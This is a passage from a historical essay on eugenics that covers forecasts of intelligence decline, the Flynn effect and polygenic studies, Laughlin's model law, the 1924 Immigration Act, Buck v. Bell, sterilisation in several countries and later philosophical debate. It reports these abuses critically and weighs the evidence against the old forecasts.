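The British psychologist Raymond Cattell estimated the size of that fall in his 1937 book *The Fight for Our National Intelligence*. The Eugenics Society had sponsored his research. According to a review signed T.A.M., he gave tests of his own design to 3,700 ten-year-olds in all the schools in Leicester and in a rural part of South Devon, and recorded how many siblings each child had. In general, the higher a child's score, the smaller the family. Cattell also tested the parents in 100 families and found that the families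 ranked in the same order by the parents' scores as by the children's.

He concluded that average IQ was falling by 3 points per generation. He predicted that, if conditions stayed the same, there would be 30 per cent more "mental defectives" in the next generation, and half the population would be "defective" in 300 years. The 300-year figure follows if the cutoff for deficiency is an IQ of 70. Ten generations at 3 points each would lower the average from 100 to 70, and about half of any normally distributed population scores below its average.

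*Intelligence and Fertility* later pointed out that Cattell's test spread people over a wider range of scores than the Binet test, so his 3 points equaled fewer than 3 on the Binet test. The paper predicted that average IQ would fall from 100 to 98.5 in a generation, but still said the outcome would be catastrophic if the trend continued.

Cattell's reviewer raised a more serious difficulty. Cattell had counted the brothers and sisters of schoolchildren, so his survey missed adults without children. If five of ten low-scoring adults had no children and the other five had four each, while ten high-scoring adults had two each, both groups would average two children per adult. But every child of the first group would have three siblings and every child of the second would have one, so a survey of schools would suggest that the low scorers were having twice as many children. The reviewer noted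 that people with very low intelligence were known to have comparatively few children, and thought Cattell hadn't allowed enough for this.

Cattell later checked his forecast by testing Leicester's ten-year-olds again, and he published the results in 1950, thirteen years after the prediction. At the predicted decline of 3 points per generation, the average score should have fallen by a little over one point, but it had risen by about that much.

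### The Scottish surveys

A much larger test took place in Scotland. On 1 June 1932, schools there gave an intelligence test to 87,498 children born in 1921, about 95 per cent of those at school. Godfrey Thomson, a professor of education at Edinburgh, had designed the test, which consisted mostly of verbal reasoning. According to the Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1932*, examiners also gave 847 children an individual version of the Binet test, and those who did well on one test mostly did well on the other, with a correlation of about 0.8.

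The organisers repeated the survey on 4 June 1947 because of what they called "the presumed decline of national intelligence". The Eugenics Society paid part of the cost. This time 70,805 children born in 1936 took the same test. Lothian Birth Cohorts' *The Scottish Mental Survey of 1947* gives their average score as 36.7 out of 76, up from 34.5 in 1932.

The historian Ramsden (2007) writes in *A differential paradox* that most people had expected the survey to show a decline. Children from larger families still had lower scores on average, but scores for the whole age group had risen. Many people concluded that the result had destroyed the eugenic case for degeneration. Thomson was more cautious. Deary reports that he suspected children had become more familiar with intelligence tests, which could raise their scores without any rise in ability. His suspicion was reasonable, but it also weakens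 the forecast of decline, because scores that depend on familiarity are poor evidence of inherited ability in both 1932 and 1947.

Thomson also shows that a person could believe the forecast without accepting the eugenic remedy. In 1930 he called the difference in birth rates the most important social problem of the day. In another lecture that year he insisted on giving everyone the best education they could enjoy, even if "the highest intelligence should be slowly bred out of the race". As late as 1949 he suggested giving extra money to poor families with bright children, to keep the children in education.

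Contemporaries called the Scottish result a paradox, but two things could explain it. Better schooling and health can raise scores faster than differences in family size lower them. The differences in family size may also have been misleading. When the American researchers Higgins, Reed and Reed included childless adults in their calculations in 1962, most of the apparent fertility advantage of low scorers disappeared. Ramsden doubts that this finding fully resolved the paradox, and adds that it encouraged a more optimistic "new eugenics" in Britain and the United States.

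### The Flynn effect

The rise in Scotland was part of a much wider trend, called the Flynn effect after the psychologist James Flynn. Test publishers regularly reset the average score to 100, which conceals any change in how many questions people get right. Researchers can measure the change by giving the same people an old test and a new one. If they average 105 on the old test and 100 on the new one, the population has gained 5 points between the two. In the United States, average scores rose by 13.8 points between 1932 and 1978, or 3 points per decade, while Cattell had expected a fall of 3 points per generation.

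Genes can't explain so large a rise in IQ scores in so short a time, and most researchers look to schooling, health and the demands of modern life for an explanation. But higher scores don't prove that people have become more intelligent in every sense. In *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, Flynn argued that rising IQ was at most half the story of twentieth-century thought, since the tests were not designed to measure critical acumen or wisdom.

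IQ scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall in several countries, but the fall in Norway doesn't appear to be the decline that Cattell predicted. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) found the same rise and fall there when they compared brothers. Differences in how many children each family had can't produce a change between brothers, so the researchers concluded that the environment had caused both the rise and the fall.

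### What modern genetic studies found

The evidence that has held up best concerns genes linked to education. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) calculated a polygenic score for Icelanders, which adds up the small statistical associations between many genetic variants and a trait, in this case years of education. They took those associations from data on 278,948 people outside Iceland. The score explained 3.74 per cent of the variation in education among Icelanders.

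Among 109,120 people born between 1910 and 1975, those with higher scores had slightly fewer children. Women one standard deviation above the average had 0.084 fewer, and men 0.054 fewer. Most of the difference arose because people with higher scores started families later. When the researchers left out children born to mothers of 21 or younger, the association among women disappeared.

Kong and colleagues estimated that the average score fell by 0.010 standard deviations per decade between 1910 and 1990. Using the test results of 1,577 Icelanders, they converted this to a decline of 0.038 IQ points per decade. Their score captured only a small part of the genetic influence on education, so they also estimated that the full decline would be 0.30 IQ points per decade if the missing part behaved in the same way. The table lists these figures beside Cattell's.

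| Estimate | Change in IQ points per decade |
|---|---|
| Cattell's forecast, at thirty years per generation | −1.0 |
| Kong and colleagues, from the measured score | −0.038 |
| Kong and colleagues, extrapolated | −0.30 |
| Flynn effect, United States, 1932 to 1978 | +3.0 |

Eugenicists were therefore right that natural selection could work against some genetic variants linked to education, but they greatly overestimated its speed and practical importance. At the measured rate, a fall of 15 IQ points would take about 4,000 years, and at the extrapolated rate about 500. Kong and colleagues warn that the effect could be profound if the trend lasted for many centuries, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom included dysgenic pressures in a 2002 list of existential risks. But birth patterns would have to stay much the same for all that time. Kong and colleagues expect selection to change with social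 conditions, and reason that variants favouring education must have spread at some point in human history.

Other studies have found more varied results. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) found that selection on education worked in opposite directions in men and women, and cites similar results from Norway, Finland and elsewhere. It also cites evidence from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, that genetic variants linked to more education are associated with having fewer children. In *Cognitive ability and fertility amongst Swedish men*, Kolk and Barclay used conscription tests and found that men with higher scores had more children on average. Men with the lowest scores had the fewest, as Cattell's reviewer had suspected.

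A polygenic score for education measures ability only indirectly, because people stay at school for many reasons, including patience, health and their parents' expectations. A year after the Icelandic study, Kong and other colleagues showed that parents' variants predict a child's education even when the child hasn't inherited them, presumably because they affect the home the child grows up in. A falling score also doesn't have to mean less education. Kari Stefansson, who worked on the 2017 study, said in Progress Educational Trust's *education genes linked to lower fertility are declining* that if educational opportunities kept improving, the educational level of society presumably would too.

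None of these studies measures how much the fate of a civilisation depends on its average polygenic score for education. Calling the change a decline in the population's quality also requires a judgement about which traits matter. Kong and colleagues made one when they described educational attainment as one of humanity's "most important traits". They also found that the average polygenic score for schizophrenia had fallen by 0.0078 standard deviations per decade among Icelanders born since 1940, compared with 0.0122 for education. Most people would welcome a lower risk of schizophrenia, but the genetic data can't be used to work out how large a reduction would make up for a lower education score.

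## How did eugenic claims become law, and where were they stopped?

By 1950, when Cattell published the test results that contradicted his own forecast, governments had been acting on such forecasts for more than forty years. *Three Generations, No Imbeciles* (Lombardo, 1985) counts at least 32 American states that passed sterilisation laws at some point, and Germany passed a far harsher law in 1933. Britain, where the eugenics movement began, never passed a sterilisation law, but it detained many people whom officials classed as feeble-minded.

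### The Eugenics Record Office and its model law

Mary Harriman, the widow of a railway magnate, gave Charles Davenport the money to open his Eugenics Record Office. The Carnegie Institution of Washington, a large private funder of science, took over the costs in 1917. Davenport appointed Harry Laughlin, a former school superintendent from Iowa who knew a lot about breeding, to run the office. Laughlin used the office's collection of family pedigrees to campaign for laws.

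Indiana passed the first state sterilisation law in 1907, according to *To what extent were ideas and beliefs about eugenics held* (2004). Other states followed, but their laws were often badly drafted, and courts overturned several. In 1922 Harry Laughlin published a model law for legislatures to copy. *Harry Laughlin's Model Law*, by Wellerstein, reproduces the text, whose title page lists Laughlin's posts at the Carnegie Institution and the Municipal Court of Chicago.

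Laughlin wanted states to sterilise "socially inadequate" people who were likely to have socially inadequate children. He defined them as people who persistently failed, compared with normal persons, to be useful members of society, whatever the cause. He listed the feeble-minded, the insane, criminals, epileptics, drunkards, people who were blind, deaf or deformed, and "dependent" people, including orphans, the homeless and paupers. Orphans are dependent because their parents have died, so the category reflected misfortune as much as heredity. Wellerstein notes that Laughlin himself had epilepsy and would have qualified for sterilisation under his own law.

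### Laughlin and the Immigration Act of 1924

Laughlin also worked for Congress. In 1920 he told the House of Representatives' immigration committee that a nation's character depended mainly on its people's inherited physical, mental and moral traits. The committee's chairman, Albert Johnson, was already a determined opponent of immigration, and he asked Laughlin for a series of studies. Hansen and King (2001), in *Eugenic Ideas, Political Interests, and Policy Variance*, describe how Johnson gave the eugenicists an official platform while Laughlin provided him with a case that looked scientific.

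Laughlin's 1922 study used the 1910 census to calculate how many people of each nationality the country's public institutions would be expected to hold. He compared these "quotas" with the actual numbers on 1 January 1921, and concluded that recent immigrants had more "inborn socially inadequate qualities" than older stocks. But a nationality whose numbers had grown since 1910 would exceed its quota even if its members were no more likely than anyone else to enter an asylum. A count of inmates also can't show that anything is inborn, because poor people with no relatives nearby are more likely to end up in public care.

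Officials repeated the findings without these doubts. In 1923 the Department of Labor called Laughlin "one of the world's best known scientists" and reported that people born abroad made up 14.70 per cent of the population but 20.63 per cent of those in public institutions. Age explains some of that gap, since few immigrants were small children and small children seldom entered asylums.

The Immigration Act of 1924 limited each nationality to a yearly quota of 2 per cent of the number living in the United States in 1890, before most southern and eastern Europeans had arrived. From 1929, a new formula set a total quota of about 150,000 and divided it according to the national origins of the white population. Hansen and King call the eugenicists' research the "blueprint" for this policy. They argue that eugenic ideas strengthened the case for restriction because more people would support a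 policy that seemed scientific.

This is plausible, but "blueprint" is too strong. Congress began excluding Chinese labourers in 1882, a year before Galton coined the word "eugenics". By the mid-1890s an anti-immigrant association had two million members. In 1910 a congressional commission recommended limits by "race". Congress imposed a literacy test in 1917 and set the first numerical quotas in 1921, before Laughlin had finished his main study. The House then passed the 1924 bill by 323 votes to 71, so it is unlikely that any one witness decided the result.

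Congress didn't follow Laughlin's numbers closely either. He named Ireland, along with Russia, Poland and others, among the countries that exceeded his quotas for insanity. Yet under the 1924 Act the Irish Free State could send more than 28,000 people a year, while Italy could send fewer than 4,000. Legislators acting on the asylum figures would have cut Irish immigration too, but Congress used Laughlin's work where it agreed with the preferences its members already had.

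### Courts reject the early sterilisation laws

Sterilisation met more resistance than immigration quotas did, and much of it came from judges. A federal court in Iowa in 1914 and Indiana's supreme court in 1921 ruled that sterilisation laws violated the constitutional right to due process, because officials could order an operation without a proper hearing. Courts in New Jersey in 1913, and in Michigan and New York in 1918, ruled that the laws treated people unequally, because they applied to patients in public institutions but not to people with the same condition who lived at home.

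The New Jersey judges also argued that if a legislature could sterilise people with epilepsy for the good of society, a later majority might use the same power against people of another race whom it considered undesirable. This argument did not depend on whether epilepsy was hereditary.

But a well-drafted statute could meet both constitutional objections. A court struck down Indiana's law in 1921, and the state passed a new one in 1927. New York did not replace its law, and the difference is visible in the state totals in Wellerstein's *States of Eugenics*. New York sterilised 42 people, Indiana 2,424, and California, the state with the most operations, 20,108.

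### How Virginia got its law

The law that reached the Supreme Court began with Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded. From 1911 he urged the state to sterilise inmates of its institutions. He described feeble-mindedness as a "blight on mankind" and linked it to crime, prostitution, drink and the cost of charity. In 1916 his friend Aubrey Strode, a lawyer and state senator, wrote a law that allowed the Colony to give patients whatever "moral, medical and surgical treatment" it thought proper. The law didn't mention sterilisation, but within days of its taking effect Priddy asked the Colony's board for permission to sterilise eight women. Irving Whitehead, a board member, proposed that the board agree, and over the next year he helped approve more than two dozen sterilisations.

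Two of the women were Willie Mallory and her daughter Jessie. In September 1916 the police raided the Mallorys' home in Richmond while Willie's husband George was away working at a sawmill, and accused Willie of running a brothel. She later testified that a doctor asked her whether she could tell if there was salt in the bread and whether she could tie her shoes, then said he couldn't get her committed. She said a probation officer told him to write that she was "unable to control her nerves". Priddy sterilised Willie and Jessie and kept a younger daughter, Nannie, at the Colony.

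George Mallory wrote to demand Nannie's return, telling Priddy, "I am a humanbeen as well as you are". Priddy threatened to have him arrested. The family won Nannie's release in court, but lost a claim for damages after Priddy testified that the operation on Willie had been medically necessary and that she had asked for it. The judge reportedly warned him to stop sterilising patients until the law changed. Priddy continued, but recorded "pelvic disease" as the reason.

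Priddy now wanted a law that named the operation. Legislators laughed at his first bill, which received one vote. In 1923, with Virginia short of money, the governor attended meetings of the state hospital board and demanded savings. The board proposed to sterilise patients so that they could leave, earn a living and "not propagate their kind". Strode drafted a new bill, borrowing language from Laughlin's model law, and it passed in March 1924 with two votes against. Lombardo concludes that it passed because of the state's finances, not a general belief in eugenics. The contrast between the two votes supports him, but the promise that sterilisation would reduce the number of future patients depended on the eugenic claim.

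### Buck v. Bell

Priddy remembered the Mallory case and wanted a court ruling before he operated on anyone under the new law. He chose Carrie Buck for the test case. She was eighteen, and her foster parents had committed her to the Colony, where her mother Emma was already an inmate, after she became pregnant. Priddy told the board that Buck was feeble-minded and a "moral delinquent", and the board ordered her sterilisation. Strode defended the order in court. Buck's state-appointed guardian hired Whitehead to oppose him. Whitehead was Strode's boyhood friend, had approved Priddy's earlier operations, and had a Colony building named after him.

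The trial took place on 18 November 1924. Seven of Strode's eleven witnesses had either never met Buck or would not give an opinion on her mental condition. A nurse thought that Buck's baby, Vivian, then seven months old, was "not quite normal". Arthur Estabrook, another researcher employed by the Carnegie Institution, testified that Buck was feeble-minded and likely to have children like herself. According to an account of the trial, *Buck v. Bell*, Priddy said that sterilising her would remove a possible source of an "incalculable number" of feeble-minded descendants and help to raise the general mental average.

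Laughlin gave his evidence in writing from New York and never examined Buck. He based his conclusions on a test score and a description of her family that Priddy had sent him. Lombardo shows that Laughlin was quoting Priddy when he placed the Bucks in the "shiftless, ignorant, and worthless class of anti-social whites", though DocsTeach's *Deposition of Harry H. Laughlin* presents the description as Laughlin's own. The court therefore heard Priddy's opinion twice, the second time with the authority of a national expert.

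Whitehead called no witnesses and didn't challenge the theory of heredity. When the case went to Virginia's highest court, Strode filed a forty-four-page brief and Whitehead filed one of barely eight pages. In December 1925, after that court also upheld the law, the two men appeared together before the Colony's board and advised it that the case was "in admirable shape" to go to the United States Supreme Court.

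The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1927 by eight votes to one. Writing for the Court, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes found that Virginia had given Buck all the hearings and appeals that due process required. He accepted the uncontested claim that her children would probably be socially inadequate. Milestone Documents' *Buck v. Bell* summarises his argument that a nation that may ask its "best citizens" to die in war may ask a smaller sacrifice of people who already drain its strength. American Heritage quotes his claim that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He dismissed the complaint of unequal treatment by arguing that sterilised patients could leave, making room in the institutions for others. He ended with the sentence "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

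Vaccination is a weak comparison. The earlier case Holmes relied on involved smallpox, which an infected person can pass to neighbours within days, and a man who refused the vaccine had to pay five dollars. Buck had no contagious disease, and she faced surgery that would permanently prevent her from having children. After the Court ruled, Whitehead petitioned for a rehearing, making much the same objection and questioning the science for the first time. The justices refused. John Bell, who had succeeded Priddy as superintendent, sterilised Buck on 19 October 1927.

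None of the three generations fitted the description "imbecile". By the Colony's own tests, Carrie and Emma Buck ranked as morons, a higher grade. Lombardo found school records in which Carrie's teacher had written "very good" for conduct and lessons and recommended her for promotion. Vivian made her school's honour roll before she died of an infectious disease at eight. Carrie sang in church choirs, was a keen reader all her life, and died in 1983.

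Carrie Buck told Lombardo in a December 1982 interview that she became pregnant when her foster mother's nephew raped her. No court tried that charge, so it rests on her word, but the trial record is consistent with it. Her foster father had told a social worker that he wanted to send the pregnant girl to an institution, and the couple gave contradictory accounts of when her supposed symptoms began. Lombardo has firmer evidence that the lawyers colluded, because the board's own minutes record it. He also thinks an honest defence might have overturned the law, but that is less certain, given how readily eight justices accepted Holmes's reasoning.

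Twenty states passed sterilisation laws in the ten years after Buck v. Bell, most closely modelled on Virginia's. The Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law in 1942 because it provided for sterilising repeat thieves but not embezzlers. It left Buck v. Bell standing, however. Encyclopedia Virginia reports that the Court has never overturned the decision and that Nazi defendants cited it at the Nuremberg trials.

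### Totals, and what counts as consent

| Country | Period | People sterilised | Operations included |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1907 to the 1960s | More than 60,000 | Those under state eugenic laws, with or without recorded consent |
| Germany | 1934 to 1945 | 350,000 to over 400,000 | Those under the 1933 law |
| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | About 63,000 | All those under the sterilisation laws, including ones that patients requested |

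Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Harry Hamilton Laughlin (1880-1943)* puts the American total at about 3,000 sterilizations by 1924, so most came after the Virginia law and the ruling that upheld it. The state figures in *States of Eugenics* add up to about 63,700, nearly a third of them in California. That total may be slightly low, because it includes 7,162 sterilizations in Virginia, where Lombardo counts more than 8,300, partly because he continues to 1972.

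Archives and historians agree that Germany's sterilization law drew on Laughlin's model law. Special courts of judges and doctors decided each case, and police could take people to surgery by force. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory puts the number of people sterilized in Germany at over 400,000, while Milestone Documents puts it at about 350,000. Lombardo mentions "millions" in passing, which is far too high.

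Sweden's total was similar to the American one, in a population about a twentieth the size. The totals aren't directly comparable, because Sweden's includes many women who wanted the operation, for medical reasons or because they had enough children. A government inquiry that finished in 2000 estimated that officials had forced about 21,000 people to be sterilised and pressed another 6,000 into signing an application. It couldn't classify 4,000 more. Under the laws of 1934 and 1941, doctors could operate without consent only on people they judged legally incapable of giving it. Everyone else had to sign, but officials could make sterilisation a condition of leaving an institution, having an abortion or marrying.

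The same kind of pressure is hard to see in American records. Cold Spring Harbor describes all 60,000 operations as involuntary, although some states asked for the consent of the patient or a relative. That consent was often weak evidence that the patient was willing, since a patient who can go home only after surgery may well sign the form. Priddy insisted that Willie and Jessie Mallory had asked for their operations, and Carrie Buck's foster parents said they would take her back if she had been sterilised.

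### Detention in Britain

British eugenicists won their main victory early, when Parliament let officials detain people they classed as mentally deficient. Cain writes in *Mental Deficiency Act 1913 (UK) and Karl Pearson’s Absence* that the Eugenics Education Society played a big part in the campaign. The government introduced a first bill in 1912, which would have allowed the detention of people if officials thought that preventing them from having children was desirable in the interests of the community. Only nineteen members voted against the bill at its main debate.

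Josiah Wedgwood, a Liberal member of Parliament, fought the bill so stubbornly in committee that the government ran out of time and withdrew it. The Home Secretary, Reginald McKenna, introduced a new version in May 1913 and credited Wedgwood and another Liberal, Frederick Booth, with many of the changes. According to Hansard (1913), the official record of debates, McKenna said he had removed any reference to "the Eugenic idea" and any power for ministers to add new categories of people without a new Act. The government also dropped a clause requiring local authorities to make what Wedgwood called a "black list" of all the defectives in their area (Hansard, 1914).

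Under the new bill, officials could detain a feeble-minded person only if that person also met another condition, such as being neglected, convicted of a crime or habitually drunk. One such condition was being an unmarried woman who was pregnant or giving birth while receiving poor relief. This condition applied to a woman because she was poor and having a child, and it left out unmarried mothers with their own money, although McKenna said the bill existed to protect individual sufferers.

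Wedgwood accepted that some people needed care, and cited a home near Birmingham that he believed had 4,000 applications for one vacancy. He wanted the state to pay for more homes like it and leave the doors unlocked. He objected to "government by experts" and to the claim that a royal commission's advice settled the matter. In the resumed debate, he went through the bill clause by clause (Hansard, 1913). Hearings could be private, a court could commit a convicted person without a medical certificate, and after the first two years officials would review each case only every five years. "It is only the poor who are inspected," he told the House. He also asked that women be released once they were too old to have children, which suggests he still saw a eugenic purpose behind the detention.

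Community Living's *The lone libertarian* calls Josiah Wedgwood's opposition to the 1913 Mental Deficiency Bill doomed, and only three members opposed the bill in the final vote. The Act kept some 65,000 people in institutions at its height and wasn't repealed until 1959. But Wedgwood had narrowed it by asking who would be locked up, on whose word, and how they would get out, without disputing the science in any detail.

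### The defeat of sterilisation in Britain

Surgeons in Britain could not legally sterilise anyone except for medical treatment, even at the patient's request, as The Spectator's *The Sterilization Bill* explained in 1931. On 21 July that year Archibald Church, a Labour member of Parliament, asked the House of Commons for leave to introduce a bill he had prepared with the Eugenics Society to change this. The bill required the agreement of the patient, of a spouse, parent or guardian, of the national Board of Control and of a magistrate. Church claimed that 45 to 80 per cent of mental defectives had inherited their condition, and listed fifty-three local councils among his supporters.

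The bill's sponsor then weakened his own case by telling the House that he considered it "merely a first step" towards the compulsory sterilisation of the unfit. His remark supported the fear that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

Hyacinth Morgan, a doctor and Labour member, replied that it was "anti-working class legislation". He asked why no expert ever recommended sterilisation for Europe's royal families, some of which carried haemophilia, a hereditary bleeding disease. He said that a child of ten couldn't consent to sterilisation, and that a state that could maim one group for the good of others would find more groups to maim. Hansard records that the House refused Church's request by 167 votes to 89.

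Morgan's science was not always better than Church's. He blamed poverty for most mental deficiency, but he also gave some meaningless odds about germ cells. He did not think highly of the people he was defending, and warned that sterilised defectives would roam the country spreading disease and endangering women and children. He preferred to keep them in institutions. The bill failed because its opponents had the votes, not because they understood heredity or sided with the patients.

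The Eugenics Society tried again through a government committee. The committee's chairman, the civil servant Laurence Brock, supported the Society, and its members included Ronald Fisher, who had helped draft the Society's bill. The committee held thirty-six meetings, heard sixty witnesses and in 1934 unanimously recommended voluntary sterilisation. In 1935 the health minister, Hilton Young, told a deputation that he was persuaded of the "desirability" of the committee's proposals. But he said the report had left the old opposition "unshaken", and he did not introduce a bill.

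Much of that opposition was Catholic. Pope Pius XI had condemned compulsory sterilisation in an encyclical at the end of 1930. Catholics were a small part of the British population, but Hansen and King find that they gained influence by allying with the labour movement. In the United States, historians usually attribute Justice Pierce Butler's lone dissent in Carrie Buck's favour to his Catholic faith, though he wrote no opinion explaining his vote.

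### Why Britain and the United States differed

Eugenic proposals became law more readily in the United States than in Britain, even though a British government with a majority can usually pass whatever it wants, while an American bill has to get past two chambers and the courts. Hansen and King find that eugenic ideas were about equally strong in both countries. They explain the difference by whether the ideas served politicians' interests, whether a well-placed enthusiast took them up, and whether the timing was right. In the United States, restricting immigration was popular, and Congressman Albert Johnson built his career on it. In Britain, a minister who backed sterilisation would have angered Labour and Catholic voters for little gain.

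Timing is the weakest explanation for the British campaign's failure. Germany's law took effect in January 1934 and later discredited the campaign, but the Commons had rejected Church's bill two and a half years earlier.

Hansen and King compare British sterilisation policy with American immigration policy, because individual states set sterilisation policy in America. The comparison is uneven because Congress could turn away would-be immigrants, who had no votes, whereas British members of Parliament were discussing their own constituents. Virginia is a closer match for Britain and supports Hansen and King's explanation well. Priddy was the enthusiast, Strode was a former senator who knew the legislature well, and the governor wanted to save money. The patients were poor and isolated, and no organised group spoke for them while the law was passing.

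Many members of working-class organisations turned against eugenics when it took the form of surgery that they expected doctors and magistrates to order for the poor, but the organisations did not oppose eugenics as such. In 1913 a deputation from the Manchester and Salford trades council presented a petition with 33,000 signatures in favour of detaining the feeble-minded. One woman in the deputation complained that respectable families were limiting how many children they had while "this class of person" was not. In 1931 several Labour members, including Ellen Wilkinson, voted with Church.

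### The scientists who objected

Some American scientists objected early, but legislators had little reason to listen. The anthropologist Franz Boas measured nearly 18,000 immigrants and their children for the same commission that recommended limits by race in 1910. He reported that children born in America had different head shapes from their relatives born abroad, although most experts then treated head shape as a fixed mark of race. The commission published his results but recommended restriction anyway. In 1916 Boas warned that eugenics might endanger the people who relied on it.

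The geneticist H. S. Jennings checked Laughlin's immigration figures before Congress voted in 1924. He pointed out that they showed no clear divide between northern and western Europeans and the rest, because Irish immigrants did so badly in them. Johnson's committee gave him a few minutes to speak at the end of its hearings. In November 1927 Raymond Pearl, a biologist who had once supported eugenics, attacked it in a popular magazine as a mixture of poor sociology with class and race prejudice. His article attracted wide attention, but it came out a month after Bell had sterilised Carrie Buck.

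In Britain the biologist Lancelot Hogben argued from about 1930 that eugenicists could not separate heredity from environment in the way their policies required. The psychiatrist Lionel Penrose examined 1,280 patients at an institution in Colchester and found many causes of mental deficiency, but he published the full survey only in 1938, after the sterilisation campaign had stalled. Hansen and King note that disagreement among scientists troubled the British campaign throughout. This disagreement probably made it easier for Young, a cautious minister, to refuse. But when he gave his reasons in 1935, he cited religious objections and an unprepared public, and the one scientific committee report he had before him supported sterilisation.

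The critics had their clearest success against the Eugenics Record Office. In 1935 the Carnegie Institution sent scientists to review the office's work, and they judged its enormous collection of records unsatisfactory for studying human genetics. Fieldworkers had recorded traits such as loyalty, self-respect and a sense of humour, which the reviewers thought an outsider could seldom know. The reviewers also told the office to stop campaigning for sterilisation and immigration restriction. Vannevar Bush, the Institution's new president, forced Laughlin to retire in 1939, and the office closed at the end of that year.

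By then the Carnegie Institution had funded the office for more than twenty years, and the laws no longer depended on it. In *Sterilized by the State*, Hansen and King describe how the heads of American institutions continued the sterilisations after 1945 but changed their arguments to avoid any association with the Nazis. Virginia sterilised patients until 1972, repealed its 1924 law in 1974, and apologised to the victims in 2002.

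## Did eugenics fail through bad science, bad values or the use of force?

Almost everyone who writes about eugenics today condemns it, but writers disagree about what was wrong with it. *Looking into the shadow* (Cavaliere, 2018) traces this disagreement through debates about reproductive technology. Writers who blame coercion and bad genetics tend to defend modern embryo screening, because parents choose it freely and the genetics has improved. Those who blame contempt for disabled people, or the wish to perfect the population, tend to oppose it, because they think those attitudes have survived. Cavaliere adds that few people on either side rely on detailed history.

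The usual explanations for what was wrong with eugenics are false science, prejudice, state force, an unfair distribution of burdens, and the ranking of human lives itself. One way to test each explanation is to find a case without the supposed fault and ask whether anything objectionable remains. If it does, that fault can't be the whole explanation.

### False science

In *Defending eugenics*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2018) puts most of the blame on factual errors. He grants that the evidence in Buck v. Bell was flimsy but calls the decision's moral foundations "defensible". On his reading, the Court held that the state may sometimes restrict people who can't make competent choices, or whose choices would seriously harm others, if it uses the mildest means available. Most people accept such principles elsewhere. He concludes that the rejection of eugenics after the Second World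 War had more to do with empirical assumptions, such as how much anyone knew about genetics.

Factual errors mattered. Carrie Buck had done well at school, and an honest account of her abilities would have removed the stated reason for sterilising her. But H. S. Jennings understood that sterilisation would prevent few cases, and still counted each one prevented as a gain. *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, an essay on reproductive genetics, describes how some eugenicists likewise kept the policy when genetics weakened the claim that it would protect the gene pool, and justified it instead by the burden that "undesirable" children placed on society.

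Someone can correct the old eugenicists' mistakes and still consider letting officials decide who has children. Anomaly rejects their racial theories and the idea that genes determine everything about a person, and he mostly recommends free contraception and genetic counselling. Yet he also sees a case in principle for licensing parents, partly because some of them pass on "an undesirable genetic endowment". His main worries about licensing are corrupt officials, black markets and a lack of public support.

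Steve Fuller's essay in The Conversation calls eugenics a research programme with many false theories, but he denies that it was a pseudoscience in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense, meaning a belief that no observation could refute. Cattell's forecast supports Fuller, because Cattell tested his prediction that test scores would fall and published the rise he found. Goddard's reasoning is closer to Popper's description. When two of Emma Wolverton's half-siblings tested normal, he expected their defect to appear later.

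According to *History of Eugenics in Otorhinolaryngology* (2024), eugenics was a central part of medical science until about 1945, so checking whether its supporters were real scientists would not have revealed the danger. Fuller claims that modern societies long ago accepted the central premise of eugenics, that making people better may require making better people. This is too strong. Free school meals help whichever children come to school, without anyone choosing which children should be born.

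### Prejudice

Prejudice explains much of what false science does not, such as Elizabeth Kite's confidence that she could diagnose a poor family at a glance. It explains less about Charles Clarke, the Toronto psychiatrist who recommended preventing people with low test scores from having children. In an essay for the Eugenics Archive, Matthew Barker cites evidence that Clarke acted from compassion. Clarke had worked for years to improve conditions for asylum patients and hated the stigma attached to them.

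The American geneticist H. J. Muller is another difficult case. *Genetic Engineering and Eugenics* (Paul, 2001) recounts how he warned in 1949 that humanity was deteriorating under a growing load of harmful mutations. He blamed radiation, and medicine for keeping people alive to have children. Earlier forecasts of decline had usually blamed particular groups, but Muller thought everyone carried such mutations: "none of us can cast stones, for we are all fellow mutants together". He assumed that the people with the heaviest load would choose not to have children. Fuller adds that eugenics had enthusiastic support in Mexico, Iran and China without any white supremacist ideology.

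Eugenics therefore did not require hatred of a race or class. A subtler prejudice was more widespread. Cavaliere (2019) argues in *The problem with reproductive freedom* that beliefs about people's economic worth turned into beliefs about their moral worth. Clarke could have been fond of his patients and still have thought their wish for children mattered less than other people's.

### State force

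Without legal force, Priddy could not have acted on his low opinion of Carrie Buck. Many writers therefore treat compulsion as the main wrong. Paul points out that most short histories of eugenics concentrate on the Nazis and compulsory sterilisation, so readers naturally conclude that the state should stay out of reproduction. Enthusiasts for genetic engineering welcome that conclusion. Many critics of the technology tell this history even though it weakens their case for state regulation or a ban.

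But not all eugenics was compulsory. Galton wanted dowries for gifted young women and cheap houses for promising couples. *Genomic emancipation* describes a hypothetical government that pays only light-skinned people to have children. The policy is wrong even though nobody has to accept the money or loses the right to have a family. Voluntary schemes can also become compulsory in practice, as they did in Sweden when officials refused to release people from institutions unless they signed a consent to sterilization.

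Paul explains that Bertrand Russell thought reformers always imagine that people like themselves will run their reforms. Scientists might hope to breed for genius, but Russell expected the state to breed "the types desired by the average official", who would probably prefer obedient citizens. His objection applies to voluntary schemes too, because an official can favour obedience when handing out dowries as easily as when ordering operations.

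### Who paid the price

In *Can we learn from eugenics?* (1999), the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked whether anything in eugenic doctrine was inherently wrong. He considered and rejected four possible answers, and concluded that the challenge eugenics poses for modern genetics is one of social justice. *From Chance to Choice* (2000), which he wrote with Allen Buchanan, Dan Brock and Norman Daniels, also settled on justice, after considering whether eugenicists went wrong by replacing people instead of treating them, imposing one ideal of human excellence, violating reproductive freedom, or giving the state control.

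For Buchanan and his co-authors, whom Cavaliere quotes, the central question is "who would benefit and at whose expenses?" Eugenicists promised to benefit humankind, but they locked up and sterilised the people whose genes they didn't want. Buchanan and his co-authors do not object to caring about the inheritance of a whole population, and say that "the social goal is not automatically suspect".

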